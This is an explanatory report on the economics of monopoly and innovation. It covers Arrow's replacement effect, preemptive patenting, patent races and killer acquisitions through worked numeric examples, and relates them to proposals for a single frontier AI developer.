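# Do monopolists innovate and deploy more slowly than competing firms?

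## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

Economists have disagreed for more than eighty years about whether a firm with no rivals innovates more slowly than firms with competitors. Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1942 that the prospect of market power and large scale makes innovation worth paying for. Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a monopolist gains less from an innovation than a firm with no existing profits to lose. *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation* (Griffith and Van Reenen, 2021) describes the question as one of the oldest in social science. The answer matters to competition authorities, who must decide which mergers to challenge. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert, 2006) reports that US agencies challenged 109 mergers between 2000 and 2003 and cited effects on innovation in 41 of them.

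The question has recently come up about artificial intelligence, where a handful of companies build the most capable models (the "frontier"). Many of their employees think competition makes the companies hurry. In July 2026, 1,386 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

One proposed remedy is a single developer. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes rivals who wish, or claim to wish, to slow down and spend more on safety but cannot, because the others would overtake them. A unified project would let them strike the balance they prefer. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose outlawing advanced AI development everywhere except in one international facility, with a mandate to build as safely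 as possible rather than as soon as possible. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a US-led partnership of allies that could take frontier development "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one". To the extent that such plans promise a slower pace, they depend on the economic premise that removing rivals removes the pressure to hurry.

That premise is uncertain. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) is a research note on merging Western efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at all cognitive work). It predicts that merging would reduce racing between Western projects, "but maybe not a lot less", because teams inside one project can still race each other and regulation could reduce racing between separate projects. Merging could either intensify or ease the race with China.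 A single project would also lack competitors' strong incentive to sell better products sooner, though this point concerns releasing technology rather than developing it.

### Four ways to be slow

A firm can be "slower" because it spends less on research, spends as much but invents later, or invents on time but keeps the result off the market. Its users can also be slow to adopt what it sells. People who argue about monopoly often switch between these meanings, and evidence for one may have little bearing on the others.

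The OECD's *Oslo Manual 2018*, an international handbook for measuring innovation, counts a new idea or prototype as an innovation once an organization makes it available to users or puts it to work in its own operations. This step, which the manual calls implementation, separates an innovation from an invention. The innovation's economic effect then depends on how widely it spreads. An AI company whose engineers work with a new model for months before any customer gets access has already innovated by the OECD's standard. In this report, *release* therefore means making a developed product or model available to outside users, while *internal use* means a developer's use of a model inside its own organization, whether or not outsiders ever get it. *Adoption* is a firm's decision to start using a technology that already exists.

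The telephone answering machine went through these stages at very different speeds. In the 1930s, engineers at Bell Labs, which was owned by the American telephone monopoly AT&T, built a working answering machine that recorded on magnetic tape. Recording History's *AT&T's Response* reports that the company's executives were horrified because they thought easy recording would destroy the sense of privacy on the telephone. According to Gizmodo's *How Ma Bell Shelved the Future for 60 Years*, AT&T ordered the Labs to stop all research into magnetic storage, and the work stayed hidden until the historian Mark Clark came across the inventor's notebook in the 1990s. Morton's *Answering Machines* says that the Bell companies first leased the machines in 1950, after new regulations had let other makers sell theirs, and that most households did not own one until the mid-1990s. AT&T was quick to invent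 the machine but slow to release it. Widespread adoption came later still, because of high prices as well as the restrictions AT&T kept in force.

A gap between invention and release does not prove that anyone suppressed the invention. Kodak engineer Steve Sasson built a portable digital camera in 1975, and the company patented it but did not put it on sale. According to Snopes, the camera was not ready, there was no real market for it, and Kodak kept developing the technology, so the popular account that Kodak was protecting its film business is an oversimplification.

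### Secure and contested monopolies

The answer depends heavily on how secure the monopoly is. A *secure monopoly* is a sole seller that no other firm can displace, for example because the law bars entry. A *contested monopoly* is also a sole seller, but a newcomer could displace or join it by innovating first. AT&T in the 1930s was about as secure as a private company gets, since it forbade customers to use other companies' equipment on its system, as Smithsonian Magazine notes. Shapiro (2012), in *Competition and Innovation*, puts less weight on the number of sellers than on contestability. Contestability is how far profitable sales shift to whichever firm offers customers more.

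Plans for a *sole developer*, the only organization able to build AI models at the frontier, differ on whether its monopoly would be secure. The facility that Hausenloy and colleagues propose would have a secure monopoly, because the member states would bar everyone else from training models with more than a set amount of computing power. A single American project would not have one while Chinese developers follow closely, and Finke puts the gap at around seven months. Such a project could also be created specifically to race. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a 2024 report in which the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

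Why security should matter to a firm's pace becomes clearer once the incentive is written as a subtraction. In Gilbert's definition, the incentive to innovate is the profit a firm can earn if it invests in research minus the profit it would earn if it did not. The result is the firm's *incremental profit*:

incentive to innovate = profit with the innovation − profit without it

The second term is easy to overlook, and it can differ from today's profit. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a monopolist earns $100 million a year and that a new product would raise this to $110 million. If no other firm can launch the product, the monopolist gains $10 million a year by innovating, before the cost of the research, and a year's delay costs it no more than that. Now suppose a newcomer is ready to launch the same product, and that its launch would cut the incumbent's profit to $40 million. Launching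 first is then worth $70 million a year to the incumbent, although neither its present profit nor the product has changed.

Schumpeter focuses on the first term, the profit a firm earns if it innovates, which shrinks if competitors enter the market afterward. Arrow focuses on the second, the profit it earns if it doesn't innovate, which is large for a secure monopolist. Shapiro regards the two positions as compatible, and arithmetically that seems right. The open question is which term changes more in a particular market.

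The same subtraction applies to the decision to release an invention. By the time Bell Labs had a working answering machine, AT&T had already spent the money to invent it, so the remaining comparison was between profit with the machine on sale and profit without it. For a government project, both terms would have to measure something other than profit, such as a military lead.

### Measuring competition

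Testing these ideas requires measuring both competition and innovation, and every available measure has flaws. The simplest measure of competition is the number of firms in a market, but a market with two firms can be more competitive than one with twenty.

Measures of concentration take firms' sizes into account. The four-firm ratio is the combined market share of the four largest firms. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is the sum of every firm's squared market share, which is 10,000 for a monopoly if shares are percentages. Both use current sales, which Shapiro points out may be a poor guide to a firm's ability or incentive to develop the next product. A market can also be concentrated despite fierce competition, because only a few firms can survive where research costs a lot relative to sales.

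The *Lerner index* is price minus marginal cost, divided by price, where marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit. If a product sells for $100 and one more unit costs $90 to make, the index is 0.1. The index is zero under perfect competition, where price equals marginal cost. It measures market power more directly than a count of firms does, but researchers can rarely observe marginal cost and have to estimate it. A wide margin is also hard to interpret, because rivals may be weak or the firm may have found a cheaper way to make the product. A firm that spends heavily on research also has to charge well above marginal cost to recover that spending.

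"Competition" can mean more independent firms, easier imitation, or more similar products. Shapiro complains that many theoretical models use one of the last two meanings, leaving readers with the belief that competition discourages innovation. Easier imitation does discourage innovation, but a merger directly changes the number of independent firms, not how easy copying is or how similar products are. Merging several AI developers into one would likewise remove rivals without directly changing how easy their models are to copy.

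### Measuring innovation

The usual measures of innovation roughly match the four ways of being slow. Research spending is conveniently measured in dollars, but it is an input, and several firms pursuing the same discovery may spend far more than one firm would without finding anything extra. Companies also do not always disclose it. Griffith and Van Reenen note that even British firms listed on the stock exchange generally did not report it before 1990.

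Patents track invention more closely. One patent may cover a technology worth billions and the next a trivial improvement, so researchers often weight each by how many later patents cite it. This weighting still misses inventions that are never submitted for a patent, and Competition Policy International observes that firms choose whether to patent. Semiconductor makers often patent for defensive reasons, so their patents are a poor guide to where their technology is going. Patents also don't show whether a product was released. Kodak received one for Sasson's camera in 1978, and a patent count would include it as an innovation even though customers could not buy the camera.

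Product quality is the natural measure of what users receive. An engineer can measure a product's speed or energy use, but ease of use is harder to measure, and different users care about different things. Some researchers have used expert judgment instead. The Science Policy Research Unit, a British research group, surveyed experts to identify more than 4,000 technologically important and commercially successful innovations in the United Kingdom since the Second World War. Such a list leaves out unused patents, but it relies on the experts' sense of what was important.

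Productivity growth, usually measured by total factor productivity, is the part of a firm's output growth that growth in its inputs does not explain. Researchers can calculate it for a wide range of firms, but for most of them it mainly reflects better management or the adoption of technology that others invented. The data also seldom include each firm's own prices, which is a particular problem in studying monopoly because a firm that uses its market power to charge more can appear to have become more productive.

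### Why a raw correlation misleads

Even with decent measures of concentration and innovation, a researcher who finds that concentrated industries innovate more can't conclude from this alone that concentration helps. A successful innovator takes customers from its rivals, so the innovation may have produced the concentration. Economists call this *reverse causation*. For example, several equally placed firms might compete to develop a new product, and one of them succeeds and takes most of the market. A researcher who measures that market afterwards will find a dominant firm and plenty of recent innovation, but won't see the earlier competition that led to both.

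The error can also run in the opposite direction. Gilbert points out that a firm far behind the leader may catch up by innovating, and so create competition. A researcher who saw innovation and competition rise together might then wrongly conclude that the competition caused the innovation.

Sometimes a third factor affects both competition and innovation. From 1975 to about 1985, the US patent office granted around 80 dishwasher patents a year, and three large suppliers dominated the American market for built-in machines. By 2004, it was granting about 300 a year, and there were more independent suppliers. More competition may have led to more patents, but dishwasher technology also changed a great deal over the same years, and the European firms that entered brought new ideas as well as rivalry. Gilbert, who gives the example, thinks one can conclude very little from it.

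The same difficulty affects comparisons across economies, because some industries have more left to discover than others. In a 1984 study of 437 firms, the economist John Scott found no significant relationship between market structure and research intensity (research spending relative to sales) after allowing for differences between firms and between industries. Later researchers have followed the same firms over many years, which accounts for some of those differences, and have looked for changes in competition that innovation did not cause, such as a government privatizing an industry or breaking up a monopoly.

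## Why a secure monopolist gains less from innovation: the replacement effect

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, spends only four pages on monopoly, and much of that is algebra. The argument has five premises:

1. The invention lowers the cost of making a product that already exists. Each unit costs the same to make, however many the industry makes.
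2. The inventor has exclusive rights. Nobody can copy the invention, and the inventor can charge whatever royalty users will pay.
3. The monopoly is secure, and only the monopolist can invent. Arrow counts a monopoly that newcomers could overturn with their own innovations as closer to competition.
4. In the competitive industry, many firms sell an identical product at cost and earn no profit. The inventor licenses the new method to them.
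5. Both industries face the same buyers, who buy more when the price falls.

Arrow concludes that the gain from inventing is always smaller under monopoly than under competition. He compares gains before subtracting the cost of research, so he also assumes that research costs the same in both.

### A worked example

Suppose customers buy Q units a year at a price of P dollars, where P = 100 − Q, so they buy 20 units at $80 and 40 at $60. A monopolist facing this demand maximizes its profit by setting a price halfway between $100 and its cost per unit. If each unit costs $60 to make, it charges $80, sells 20 units and makes a profit of $400 a year.

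Now an invention cuts the cost to $50. The monopolist lowers its price to $75, sells 25 units and earns $625 a year, which is $225 more than before.

Before the invention, firms in the competitive industry sell 40 units a year at $60 each. The inventor can charge them a royalty of up to $10 a unit, since firms would go back to the old method if the royalty were higher. With a $10 royalty, the price stays at $60, and the inventor collects $10 on each of 40 units, or $400 a year.

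The saving is $10 a unit in both cases, but the monopolist makes fewer units. It saves $200 on the 20 units it already made and earns another $25 by expanding output to 25 units. Arrow proved more generally that the monopolist's gain is always less than the saving per unit times its new output (here $10 × 25 = $250), and that its new output is below the competitive industry's unless the invention is very large.

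These gains affect both whether a firm invents and how soon. If the research costs the equivalent of $300 a year, it is profitable for the inventor in the competitive industry but not for the monopolist. If it costs $100 a year, it is profitable for both, but each year of delay costs the monopolist $225 in forgone profit and the competitive inventor $400. The monopolist therefore has less reason to spend extra to finish early. It still has no reason to suppress the result, because once someone has paid for the research, using the cheaper method adds $225 a year to its profit.

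Neither inventor captures the invention's full potential value. If firms sold the product at its new cost of $50, buyers would save $10 on each of the 40 units they already bought and gain another $50 from buying ten more. Society could therefore gain $450, which is more than the inventor's $400 and twice the monopolist's $225. Arrow concludes that competition gives too little incentive to invent and monopoly gives even less.

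### Drastic innovations

If the invention instead cuts the cost to $10, a monopolist's best price is $55. Firms using the old method cannot match that price, because their costs are $60. Arrow calls such a cost reduction *drastic*, meaning that the invention's owner can charge the full monopoly price without being undercut by firms using the old technology. With the demand in this example, an innovation is drastic if it brings the cost below $20.

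The inventor in the competitive industry now sets a royalty of $45, which brings the price to $55. The industry sells 45 units, so the inventor collects $2,025. The monopolist would also earn $2,025 with the invention, but it was already earning $400, so it gains only $1,625. The $400 difference is the monopolist's old profit. The economist Jean Tirole later named this the *replacement effect*, because the monopolist's new profit partly replaces profit it already had.

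| Cost per unit falls from $60 to | Monopolist's gain | Inventor's gain in the competitive industry | Gap | Inventor's gain ÷ monopolist's gain | Society's possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $59 | $20.25 | $40 | $19.75 | 1.98 | $40.50 |
| $50 | $225 | $400 | $175 | 1.78 | $450 |
| $40 | $500 | $800 | $300 | 1.60 | $1,000 |
| $20 | $1,200 | $1,600 | $400 | 1.33 | $2,400 |
| $10 | $1,625 | $2,025 | $400 | 1.25 | $3,250 |

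As the invention gets larger, the dollar gap between the two inventors' gains grows until it levels off at the old profit of $400. The monopolist's gain keeps rising as a share of the other inventor's, from about half for a trivial improvement to about four-fifths for the cut to $10, so the replacement effect matters least, proportionally, for the biggest breakthroughs. Arrow proved that both patterns hold generally under the five premises.

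The gap is only $175 for the smaller invention, even though the monopolist has $400 of old profit in either case. Chen and Schwartz (2010), in *Product Innovation Incentives*, split the comparison into two parts that explain why. Without the invention, the monopolist earns $400 more than a competitive firm, which earns nothing. With it, the monopolist earns $625 and the competitive inventor only $400, because the inventor has to keep the price low enough to beat the old method. This $225 difference offsets more than half of the first. It disappears when the innovation is drastic, because the old method then no longer limits the inventor's price.

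So a monopolist has both an advantage and a handicap, and Arrow's ranking holds only if the handicap is larger. It is always larger under the five premises, but changing some of them can reverse the ranking.

One of these is that buyers respond to price. Suppose they bought exactly 40 units at any price up to $80. The monopolist would sell 40 units at $80 both before and after the invention, and cutting the cost to $50 would save it $400. The inventor in the competitive industry would also collect $400. The economist Thomas Holmes told Clement in *What spurs innovation?* that Arrow's effect goes away if demand doesn't respond to price at all. Existing profit therefore weakens a monopolist's incentive only if the monopolist also sells less than a competitive industry would.

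### New products

Arrow's proof covers cheaper ways of making an existing product. Much research aims instead at new products, which need not replace old ones. Gilbert points out that a monopolist selling both the old product and the new one can use them to separate customers by how much they are willing to pay.

Chen and Schwartz show how much difference this can make, using a model that goes back to the economist Harold Hotelling in 1929. Suppose 100 customers live evenly spaced along a street. Each wants one unit of a product and values it at $10 minus the trouble of walking to get it, which is $2 for the whole length of the street. (Distance can also represent how far a product is from what a customer would like best.) Product A is sold at one end of the street and costs $4 per unit to make.

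A monopolist selling only A charges $8, the most that the customer at the far end of the street will pay, and earns $400. If it adds product B at the far end, the customer farthest from either product lives in the middle of the street, so it can charge $9 for each product. It then earns $500, a gain of $100.

Now suppose competing firms sell A at its cost of $4, and one firm introduces B. That firm earns the most by charging $5, which wins the 25 nearest customers and yields a profit of $25. The monopolist gains four times as much from the same new product, which reverses Arrow's ranking.

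This happens even though half of A's customers switch to B. Economists call it *cannibalization* when a firm's new product takes sales from its older one. The monopolist's profit on A falls from $400 to $250, a loss the competitive firm doesn't suffer. But B earns the monopolist $250, ten times what it earns the competitive firm, because the monopolist also controls the price of A and can raise it, so its customers have no cheap alternative nearby.

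The result is closer if the newcomer selling B faces only one firm selling A. The newcomer would then charge $6, sell to half the street and earn $100, the same as the monopolist's gain. If B is worth $11 to customers instead of $10, the monopolist gains about $156 and the newcomer about $136. Chen and Schwartz find that in this model the secure monopolist gains more than such a newcomer whenever the new product is better than the old one, and always gains more than a firm facing competitive sellers of the old product.

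They also find limits at both extremes. If the new product is good enough to drive out the old one whoever sells it, the monopolist has nothing to coordinate, and the replacement effect means it gains less than a newcomer would, as in Arrow's drastic case. A poor product is also worth less to the monopolist than to a newcomer. If B were worth only $5 to customers, a newcomer could still make a small profit from the few who live next to it, but the monopolist would not sell B because it would rather sell those customers A. Here, unlike with a cheaper production method, a secure monopolist may decline to sell a finished product that another firm would sell.

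Customers at opposite ends of the street prefer different products. If everyone agrees that the new product is better but some people will pay more for the improvement than others, the reversal weakens to a tie. Greenstein and Ramey (1998) studied this case in *Market-Structure, Innovation and Vertical Product Differentiation*. Gilbert interprets their result as showing that the monopolist gains more, but Chen and Schwartz interpret it as showing that a secure monopolist gains the same as a firm facing competitive sellers of the old product, though small changes in customers' tastes could tip the result either way. Chen and Schwartz's interpretation is probably better, since Moresi and Schwartz (2023) derive the same equality in *Product Innovation with Vertical Differentiation*.

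The tie arises because customers decide whether to upgrade by comparing the extra quality with the extra price, regardless of whether the basic product costs $4 or $8. A firm competing against cheap basic products earns the price premium minus the extra cost of making the better version. A monopolist earns the same amount on top of its old margin on each customer who upgrades, so its gain is the same.

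Moresi and Schwartz consider a cheaper, lower-quality version of a product, such as a disposable camera. A monopolist that launches one can sometimes raise the price of its original product, because customers who find the original too expensive will buy the cheap version instead of leaving. The monopolist's gain can then exceed any newcomer's, but this depends on the mix of customers. In one set of examples where some people buy neither product, the monopolist's gain rises from about a tenth below a competitive firm's to about a third above it as the share of customers willing to pay for quality grows.

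These results show that Arrow's ranking isn't a general law for new products, but they don't establish that the opposite ranking is normal. The clearest reversals come from markets where everyone buys something even at the monopoly price. In Hotelling's street, total sales are 100 units under either monopoly or competition. Such models leave out the restriction of output that drives Arrow's result, much as the example with exactly 40 units did. Moresi and Schwartz list no result for products like A and B in a market where high prices lead some customers to buy nothing.

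A stronger incentive for the monopolist also does not necessarily help its customers. When the monopolist in the street adds an equally good product B, the customers' total benefit falls from $100 to $50, after subtracting what they pay and the trouble of walking. Those who switch to B are no better off as a group, and those who stay with A pay a dollar more. Moresi and Schwartz likewise find that consumers do worse under monopoly in every case they analyze, including cases where only the monopolist would launch the new product.

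Competing firms may also have profits of their own to lose. Arrow's competitors sell identical goods at cost, but firms with distinctive products usually earn something even when they compete hard. Gilbert gives an example where, because of this, a monopolist gains more than a competing firm from an improvement that every customer values equally. On the street, if a monopolist selling only A makes it worth $1 more to every customer, it raises the price by $1 and gains $100. Suppose instead that two rival firms sell A and B, earning $100 each, and the seller of A makes the same improvement. Competition from B stops it from raising its price by the full dollar, and it gains only about $36.

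### When others can copy the invention

Exclusive rights matter more to the competitive inventor than to the monopolist. In the original example, suppose every firm in the competitive industry can copy the $50 method for free. The price falls to $50, buyers get the entire $450 of benefit and the inventor gets nothing. A secure monopolist still gains $225 because it has no competitors that could use the method, so free copying reverses Arrow's ranking.

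Even partial copying can eliminate the advantage of competition. An inventor who keeps less than 56 percent of the $400 gains less than the monopolist's $225. For the drastic innovation the threshold is higher, at about 80 percent, because the monopolist's gain is closer to the inventor's. Copying therefore outweighs the replacement effect most easily for the largest inventions, where losing just over 20 percent of the income is enough.

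Arrow deliberately left such leaks out of the comparison with monopoly, though real inventors face them. Earlier in the chapter, Arrow argues that no legal protection can give an inventor full ownership of information, because using it productively reveals at least part of it and employees take it with them when they change firms. For example, the discovery that a metal resists high heat may prompt another inventor to test chemically related metals. In principle the second inventor owes the first something, but no workable patent law could enforce every such claim. Arrow accepts that a monopolist may keep more of the value of its inventions, and calls this the only reason to think monopoly might give the stronger incentive. One would still have to weigh this advantage against the disincentive from the profit the monopolist already earns.

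An inventor can sometimes profit even when legal rights are weak. Gilbert describes a case where each firm must pay for its own research to get the new method, and two firms that both had it would compete the price down to cost. Once one firm has succeeded, no sensible rival would pay to develop it too, so the first firm has the method to itself. This requires that copying be expensive and that rivals can see someone has already succeeded.

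In other cases, several firms invest in the same improvement. Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz modeled this in 1980, and Gilbert summarizes the results. As the number of firms rises, each firm sells less, so it gains less from a given cut in its cost per unit and makes smaller cuts. Total research spending can still rise, because more firms are paying for similar discoveries.

### When switching interrupts production

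The argument so far assumes that a monopolist maximizes profit, but the popular complaint is that monopolies are lazy. The economist John Hicks wrote in 1935 that "the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life." In a 1999 model based on this idea by Philippe Aghion and colleagues, which Gilbert describes, managers dislike the upheaval of adopting a new technology but dislike bankruptcy more. Competition makes bankruptcy more likely, so these managers innovate more when they face competition. But if managers love new technology and tend to overspend on it, the same fear of bankruptcy makes them innovate less.

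Holmes, Levine and Schmitz (2008), in *Monopoly and the Incentive to Innovate When Adoption Involves Switchover Disruptions*, offer an explanation that doesn't assume managers are lazy. They start from the point that new technology often causes trouble when a firm first installs it. Clement gives the example of Boeing's 787 airliner. Boeing asked suppliers to preassemble large sections instead of shipping parts to its factory. The suppliers fell behind, Boeing took the work back, and deliveries of the plane, which had 817 orders, were delayed. Boeing isn't a monopolist, so the case shows only that such disruptions can be large.

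The theory concerns adoption, and it works even if buyers don't respond to price, an assumption that removes Arrow's effect. Suppose buyers want exactly 40 units a year at any price. Foreign firms can make the product for $60 a unit but must pay a tariff to sell it. A domestic firm also makes it for $60 and charges $60 plus the tariff, the highest price that keeps the foreign firms out. The tariff is therefore its profit on each unit, and a higher tariff means more market power.

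A new method would cut the domestic firm's cost to $50, but installing it stops production for six months. Say the method will be useful for two years, including those six months. The firm loses 20 units of sales during the switch and then saves $10 on each of the next 60 units, or $600 in total. This saving is the same at any tariff. The cost of the lost sales isn't:

- With a $2 tariff, the firm loses $40 of profit during the switch and comes out $560 ahead.
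- With a $20 tariff, it loses $400 and comes out $200 ahead.
- With a $40 tariff, it loses $800, which is more than the method saves, so it keeps the old one.

The technology and the buyers are the same in all three cases, but the most protected firm declines to switch because its current sales are too profitable to interrupt. David Levine, who helped develop the theory, told Clement that monopolists tend to be more conservative about innovating "because they have more to lose."

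The disruption has to be severe for this to matter. If switching raised the cost to $65 for a while, firms with a $20 or a $40 tariff would both keep producing and lose $5 a unit, so the extra market power would make no difference. The firm with the $2 tariff would stop producing and lose only $2 a unit. Holmes, Levine and Schmitz find that a disruption can outweigh a monopolist's incentive to get a technology before a newcomer does, but only if it is large. The effect also disappears if a firm can keep its old production line running until the new one works, because it then loses no sales.

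## What the threat of entry does to a monopolist's incentive

A monopolist facing no threat of entry can turn down an invention and carry on as before, but a threatened monopolist may not have that option, because a newcomer might get the invention instead. In *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982), the economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery found that a threatened monopolist can therefore value an invention more than the newcomer does.

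Their model resembles an auction. As Gilbert later described it, a monopolist and a possible entrant both spend money on research, and whichever spends more is certain to win the patent. The patent gives perfect and permanent protection, and the entrant has no other way into the market. If the monopolist loses, it can still compete using its old technology.

### The efficiency effect

In the earlier example, where the price is $100 minus the number of units sold, the monopolist earns $400 a year making the product for $60 a unit. It would earn $625 a year with a method that cut the cost to $50 a unit.

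Suppose the entrant wins the patent, and each firm then decides how many units to make. The entrant makes 20 units and the incumbent, with its higher cost, makes 10, which brings the price to $70. The entrant earns $400 a year and the incumbent $100.

The entrant would therefore pay up to $400 a year for the invention. The incumbent would pay up to $525, the difference between the $625 it earns if it wins and the $100 it earns if it loses. Without the threat of entry, it would pay only $225. The extra $300 is the part of its existing profit that the entrant would destroy.

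The incumbent outbids the entrant because a monopoly earns $625 and the two rivals together earn only $500. The rivals earn less because competition lowers the price and a third of their output still comes from the more expensive method. Jean Tirole named the incumbent's advantage the *efficiency effect*. The term refers to the firms' combined profit, but customers pay $75 instead of $70 when the incumbent wins.

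| Cost per unit falls from $60 to | Secure monopolist's gain | Contested monopolist's gain | Entrant's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $59 | $20 | $251 | $196 |
| $50 | $225 | $525 | $400 |
| $40 | $500 | $856 | $711 |
| $20 | $1,200 | $1,600 | $1,600 |
| $10 | $1,625 | $2,025 | $2,025 |

The threat of entry raises a monopolist's incentive by the largest proportion when the improvement is trivial. A saving of $1 a unit is worth $20 a year to a secure monopolist and about twelve times as much to one facing entry, mostly because it keeps the entrant out. The efficiency effect disappears if the innovation is drastic, because an entrant with the new method would drive the incumbent out and earn the full monopoly profit. The two firms therefore value the patent equally.

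The same pattern can hold for new products. In the example of the street, product B was worth $100 to either a secure monopolist or a newcomer. A monopolist threatened by that newcomer would pay up to $400 for B, because it earns $500 selling both products but only $100 if the newcomer sells B.

These figures are the most the incumbent would pay, but to win the auction for the $50 method, it only has to bid slightly more than the entrant's $400. Kiedaisch applies the same idea to long-run growth, in a model where incumbents do all the research. How much they do depends on what the innovation would be worth to an entrant, so an outsider that never enters can still affect the pace of research.

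### Other incumbents, and patents for sale

The result depends on having only one incumbent. With two, each wants the other to pay for keeping the newcomer out. Suppose two incumbents both produce at $60 and the invention lowers the cost to $59. An entrant would gain about $116 a year from winning the invention. An incumbent that won it would gain only about $101 a year compared with losing it to the entrant. Gilbert credits John Vickers with proving in 1985 that an entrant can outbid established competitors when the cost saving is small enough.

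Gilbert and Newbery also assumed that the winner keeps the patent. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that the winner could sell it. If an entrant won the $50 method, it could sell the patent to the incumbent for anything between $400 and $525 a year, leaving both better off than if they competed. Salant concludes that when firms can trade patents, an entrant that is better at research always wins the race and preemptive patenting never happens. One firm still ends up with a monopoly over production, but it could just as well be the entrant, if it buys the incumbent's patent. So the threat of entry may speed up invention without giving customers a second seller.

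### When nobody knows who will succeed

In real research, the firm that spends the most doesn't always innovate first. In *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (working paper 1982, journal version 1983), Reinganum assumed that spending more raises a firm's chance of success at any moment but never guarantees it, and that past spending doesn't affect that chance. Under these assumptions, the incumbent invests less than the entrant if the innovation is drastic.

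The reason is that the incumbent keeps earning its old profit while it waits. Consider the drastic innovation that cuts the cost to $10, and suppose a firm could get it a year sooner. That year is worth $2,025 to the entrant. Its value to the incumbent depends on what would have happened otherwise:

- If the entrant would have succeeded first, the incumbent would have earned nothing that year, so it gains the full $2,025.
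- If nobody would have succeeded, the incumbent would have earned its usual $400, so it gains only $1,625.

At even odds the incumbent's average gain is $1,825. It matches the entrant's only if the entrant is certain to succeed.

The two results therefore differ on whether the biggest spender is certain to win. In Gilbert and Newbery's auction, if the incumbent doesn't get the patent, the entrant does. The incumbent's old profit gives it no reason to wait, because waiting would not preserve that profit. When success is uncertain, the old profit lasts until somebody succeeds, so the replacement effect returns.

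Even under uncertainty, the incumbent can have the stronger incentive. For the smaller cut to $50, the incumbent gains $525 if the entrant would otherwise have succeeded and $225 if nobody would have, while the entrant gains $400. By a rough calculation that ignores each firm's chance of succeeding later, the incumbent has the stronger incentive if the entrant's chance of succeeding first is above about 58 percent. Gilbert notes that even in a race like Reinganum's, an incumbent can invest more than twice as much as an entrant if the old technology is a close enough substitute for the new one.

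Both results compare an incumbent with an entrant, so neither implies that a threat of entry makes the incumbent slower than it would be without the threat. In all these examples, the threat raises the incumbent's gain from innovating, and raises it more when the entrant is more likely to succeed.

### When one firm is ahead

Reinganum assumes that past work gives a firm no advantage, so no firm can pull ahead. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and colleagues, 1983) contrasts such models with ones where research is predictable and even a tiny advantage can let the leader keep its rival out while behaving like a monopolist. Gilbert compares the leader to a sailing boat that blocks the wind of the boats behind it. It only has to stop them from overtaking, not go faster. A rival too far behind to win therefore gives the leader little reason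 to hurry.

The leader's position is less safe if research is unpredictable. In simulations that Ulrich Doraszelski published in 2003, a leader could rely on the knowledge it had built up and spend less, while the firm behind spent more to catch up. Gilbert concludes that the outcome depends on exactly how spending and experience lead to discoveries.

Some evidence fits the efficiency effect. Griffith and Van Reenen report that their earlier research with Richard Blundell on British listed companies found that companies with larger market shares tended to innovate more than others in their industry. An innovation also raised a company's stock market value by much more if the company already had a large market share. They attribute this to the incentive that Gilbert and Newbery identified. But even without a threat of entry, a large firm would gain more from a cheaper production method because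 it makes more units.

### Owning an invention without using it

A monopolist that wins the patent on the $50 method will use it, just as a monopolist facing no threat of entry would. But $300 of the $525 it was willing to pay was for keeping the entrant out, and the patent does that even if nobody uses the invention.

Suppose instead that the new method costs $65 a unit, more than the incumbent's current method. An entrant using it would still earn $100 a year, and its entry would cut the price from $80 to $75 and the incumbent's profit from $400 to $225 a year. The incumbent would therefore pay up to $175 a year for a method it would not use, and could outbid the entrant.

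Economists call it *shelving* when a monopolist patents a technology to prevent entry and then doesn't use it. According to Tauman, Weiss and Zhao (2017), Gilbert and Newbery's condition for shelving is that patenting the technology costs less than the profit the monopolist keeps by preventing entry. Customers don't benefit from the shelved patent, and they pay a higher price than they would have if a rival had entered.

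A monopolist may shelve products as well as production methods. The poor version of B, worth only $5 to customers, would earn a newcomer about $3 a year but cost the seller of A about $64, so the monopolist has good reason to buy it and keep it off the market.

### Buying a project to end it

A monopolist may also shelve an invention that is better than its own technology if the invention still costs money to finish. Suppose completing the $50 method would cost the equivalent of $300 a year. An entrant that owned the idea would complete it, because it would earn $400 and have $100 left after that cost. A monopolist that owned the idea would gain only $225, so it would not complete it.

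The monopolist still has a reason to buy the idea. If it pays the entrant $100 a year and abandons the project, it keeps its $400 profit instead of seeing it fall to $100, and is $200 better off. In this example, it buys and abandons the project whenever the remaining cost is between $225 and $400. Below $225 it would finish the project itself, and above $400 the entrant would give up without being bought.

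Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021) use a more general version of this argument in *Killer Acquisitions*. The efficiency effect makes the incumbent want to own the project, while the replacement effect makes the incumbent unwilling to finish it. They find that an incumbent may buy a project and abandon it even if the new product is better than the old one, or if the incumbent is more likely than the entrant to develop it successfully. The motive to abandon the project disappears if finishing it is free, and weakens if the incumbent already has many competitors, because the new product would then take sales mostly from other firms.

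Their leading example is Questcor, a drug company that had a monopoly on a type of hormone drug used to treat infantile spasms and other serious conditions. In 2013 it bought the US rights to develop Synacthen, a synthetic competitor, but did not develop it. The Federal Trade Commission, a US competition authority, later accused Questcor of blocking a challenge to its monopoly.

To find out how common this is, Cunningham and colleagues followed 16,015 drug projects that 4,637 companies began between 1989 and 2010. Their database records signs of continuing work, such as new clinical trials, regardless of who owns the drug. They counted a purchase as overlapping if the buyer already had a drug or project for the same condition that used the same biological mechanism. About 23 percent of acquired projects overlapped. They compared how development changed after overlapping and other purchases,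 allowing for fixed differences between drugs and for the usual course of development in each category.

After being bought by a company with a competing drug, a project was 23.4 percent less likely to show signs of development in a given year than one bought by a company without a competing drug (13.4 percent versus 17.5 percent). The two groups had not differed significantly in the three years before the purchase.

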